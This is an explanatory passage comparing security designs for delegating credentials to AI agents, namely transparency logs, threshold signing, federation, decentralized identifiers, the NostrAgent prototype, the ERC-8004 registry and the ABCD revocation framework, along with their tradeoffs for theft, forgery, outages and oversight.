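A threshold scheme makes a false delegation harder to create, while a transparency log helps Ana discover one. The airline could require proof that the issuer has added a delegation in her name to a public log before accepting it, as browsers do with certificates. Ana's software could then warn her about any entry she didn't authorize.

If the log were readable, anyone could see which agents and airlines Ana uses. The log could store hashes instead of these details, but her software would still need a way to find her entries. She could give each service a different random label and watch for new entries under those labels. Services would have to reject delegations logged under any other label. She would also depend on the monitoring software, which could miss entries as Cloudflare's did.

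When an agent restricts a token's permissions and passes it directly to another agent, no central system records the hand-off. The draft *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each step in the token itself. A service can then log the whole chain when an agent uses the token, but an unused delegation may leave no record. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), also a draft, combines tamper-evident records with a design that hides the underlying OAuth tokens from agents.

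### Several issuers, or none

In a federation, services accept credentials from several issuers, so Ana can choose which company handles her logins. A break-in at one issuer doesn't expose everyone, as long as each issuer can vouch only for its own customers. An outage at Ana's issuer still stops her agent unless she has an account with another.

Federation also requires agreements between issuers and services. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) argues that trust still depends on a few identity providers. It proposes an architecture that accepts credentials from centralized, federated and self-managed systems. But all checks pass through a "Trust Gateway" that translates between formats. If one company ran that gateway for everyone, it would be a new central intermediary.

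A decentralized identifier, or DID, lets the startup name its agent without an issuer's permission. The identifier leads to a document containing the agent's public keys. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compares several kinds. One kind, did:web, depends on the domain name system, so the startup still needs a domain. Another, did:key, needs only the key but has no way to replace it if it is stolen. With either, somebody still has to vouch for the company or person responsible for the agent.

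Some of these designs help with one kind of failure while adding another point that can fail:

| Design | Theft | Forgery | Outage | Misuse by an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-bound token | A copied token is useless without the key | The issuer can still forge | Little change | A broker without the key can't use the token |
| Narrowing token | A stolen token permits less | The issuer can still forge | Hand-offs continue without the issuer | Little change at the issuer |
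| Customer-held key | Protects stored tokens, but not those in use | Little change | Adds a key service that can fail | The broker needs the customer's key service |
| Threshold signing | A thief needs several shares | A forger needs several signers | 2-of-3 survives the loss of one party | No party can sign alone |
| Delegation log | Little change | Makes false delegations visible | Adds a log that services may depend on | Exposes false entries, but may reveal private ones |
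| Federation | Limits exposure to one issuer's customers | Works only if services limit each issuer | Other issuers keep working | Ana can switch issuers |
| Decentralized identifier | No central store of private keys | No issuer can forge the identifier's signature | Depends on where the document is | Depends on who can remove the document |

### NostrAgent

Larsen and Moghaddam combine several of these ideas in a prototype that has no central registry. It uses Nostr, a system in which people publish signed messages through servers called relays. A relay can withhold a message but can't forge one. Ana could publish her agent's identity and permissions through several relays and move to others if one excluded her.

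Each delegation names the next agent's key and refers to the delegation before it. The airline follows this chain back to Ana, checking that each delegation grants no more permission than the one before it and is signed with the right key. To revoke the travel agent's permission, Ana publishes a replacement for its delegation, marked as revoked. The next service that reads the replacement rejects the travel agent and every agent further down the chain.

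In the main tests, the software ran on one computer with simulated servers. Checking a chain of four delegations took 0.062 milliseconds, and a revocation typically reached all three test relays in 337 milliseconds. The calculations are fast, but the tests did not measure how long a revocation would take to reach thousands of airlines. In the only test on the open internet, three of five public relays accepted the messages and the other two were unreachable.

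To prepare for the theft of her key, Ana commits to the hash of her next one. A thief with her current key can't replace it with one of his own, because the new key's hash won't match the one she committed to. Ana can switch to the prepared key, but signatures from the old one remain valid for an hour by default while others learn of the switch. The switch also invalidates the delegations she issued with the old key, so she has to reissue them. If a thief gets both keys, she can't recover the identity.

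The way the prototype narrows permissions has a gap that macaroons don't have. It treats an empty list of permitted resources or actions as "no restriction", and it compares each step only with the one before. If Ana limits her travel agent to one airline, the travel agent could give a second agent an empty list, and the second agent could then authorize a third to use any airline. Larsen and Moghaddam advise setting restrictions at every step, but this works only if each agent in the chain cooperates.

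Someone with a stolen key can also publish conflicting messages to different relays during the hour before the old key expires, and NostrAgent has no independent witnesses to detect this. Agents can vouch for one another publicly, which helps newcomers judge them but reveals who deals with whom. In one test, five fake identities earned a trust score of 0.48 out of 1 for 5,000 satoshis (0.00005 bitcoin). No company vouches for the human behind an agent, and users still have to trust the software that keeps their keys.

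### An agent registry on a blockchain

A blockchain avoids some of the disagreement between relays because many computers maintain one shared record and agree on the order of changes. ERC-8004, a draft standard for agent registries, began operating on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent, which creates an entry that points to a file describing the agent. Whoever controls the blockchain account that owns the entry can update or transfer it, so a thief with that account's key could take over the entry.

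Unlike NostrAgent, ERC-8004 has been used enough to study. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by May 13. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

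Ownership was also concentrated, with the top 1% of accounts holding 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. This is partly because some platforms register agents for other people. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. No single company has to approve registrations, but a startup that registers through a platform has to trust that platform during enrolment.

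The registry also collects ratings, which are easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as belonging to coordinated groups of accounts. The median cost of a rating ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, so one rating of about −155,000 could reduce the simple average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. The standard warns against averaging every reviewer's ratings, but reliable ways to choose reviewers don't exist yet.

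The blockchain can preserve these entries perfectly even if they are false. Standards for agents on Ethereum are also immature. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 had reached final status, although companies sometimes deploy drafts.

### Revoking a permission before a trade goes through

ERC-8004 doesn't cover chains of limited permissions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called ABCD that links each agent to a human owner and limits what the agent may do and for how long. Before the agent acts, a program on the blockchain checks that the owner granted the permission and hasn't revoked it, and that it is still within its dates. The researchers analyze the design mathematically but have not built a prototype.

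A revocation can arrive too late if the agent has already submitted a trade. In the paper's example, trades above $10,000 have to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has to submit it within the first 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. An owner who is asleep could miss that deadline. A thief could also avoid the wait by making several trades just below $10,000.

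ABCD doesn't specify how to recover a lost key, so an owner who loses hers may be unable to revoke her agent's permission before it expires. The framework keeps some existing intermediaries. People can log in through their usual identity provider, and auditors or model makers vouch for agents. ABCD may show which owner's key authorized a harmful trade, but it can't make a pseudonymous owner pay more than any collateral already set aside.

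### Oversight without the power to impersonate

Suppose Ana's agent starts buying tickets that nobody requested. An airline notices and uses a shared log to find the issuer of the agent's permission. The issuer adds the permission to a shared revocation feed, and other services refuse it once they read the update. The operators of the log and the feed don't need credentials that let them buy tickets as Ana.

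Oversight and divided authority are therefore compatible in principle, but there is less evidence that they can be combined in practice. Fly.io has a permanent audit trail and a revocation feed in daily use, but one company controls the whole system. NostrAgent divides control more widely, but its testbed had only five agents.

The arrangement works best for stopping agents. A log of permissions also helps attribute an action if someone has reliably linked the agent to a person or company. The log is less useful for monitoring because it may show that an agent had permission to make a transfer without showing the transfer itself. Services would have to share more information to spot the suspicious patterns that a central broker can see, and Ana would lose some privacy.

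An operator that can add any agent to the revocation feed can exclude any agent. Letting each issuer revoke only the permissions it issued reduces this danger. For emergencies, one overseer could suspend any agent for a day, but extending the suspension would require two of three overseers. The feed's operator could still hide a revocation, so services should compare copies of the feed from several sources.

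### Slower decisions and lost keys

Requiring several parties to agree slows the response to a threat. A thief can copy a lot of data while overseers look for a second person to approve a revocation. Letting one party suspend an agent solves much of this problem, because group approval is then needed only to restore access or extend the suspension. However, Ana could still miss her flight because of a false alarm.

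Recovery is harder when no single company can reset everything. The 2-of-3 arrangement helps if Ana loses only her phone, since the broker and the recovery company can authorize a replacement. But an impostor could use the same procedure if he convinced both companies that he was Ana. A waiting period, with a warning sent to her other devices, would give her a chance to stop him but would also delay her own recovery.

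Separate companies may also collude, be subject to the same court or run the same software. Different researchers built the CAPMAS and NostrAgent prototypes, but both use an open-source library called pymacaroons, so a serious flaw in it could affect both. A threshold scheme run by independent parties is more expensive than one that divides a single company's servers into three groups.

Ordinary users are likely to manage keys badly. Fly.io's customers include many software developers, and even they rarely narrow their tokens. Ana can't be expected to compare delegation chains or keep a prepared replacement key safe for years. Her phone's software would have to do most of this by default, and a malicious update could steal keys from millions of people. Splitting each key among three parties protects users only if the same update can't reach two of the shares.
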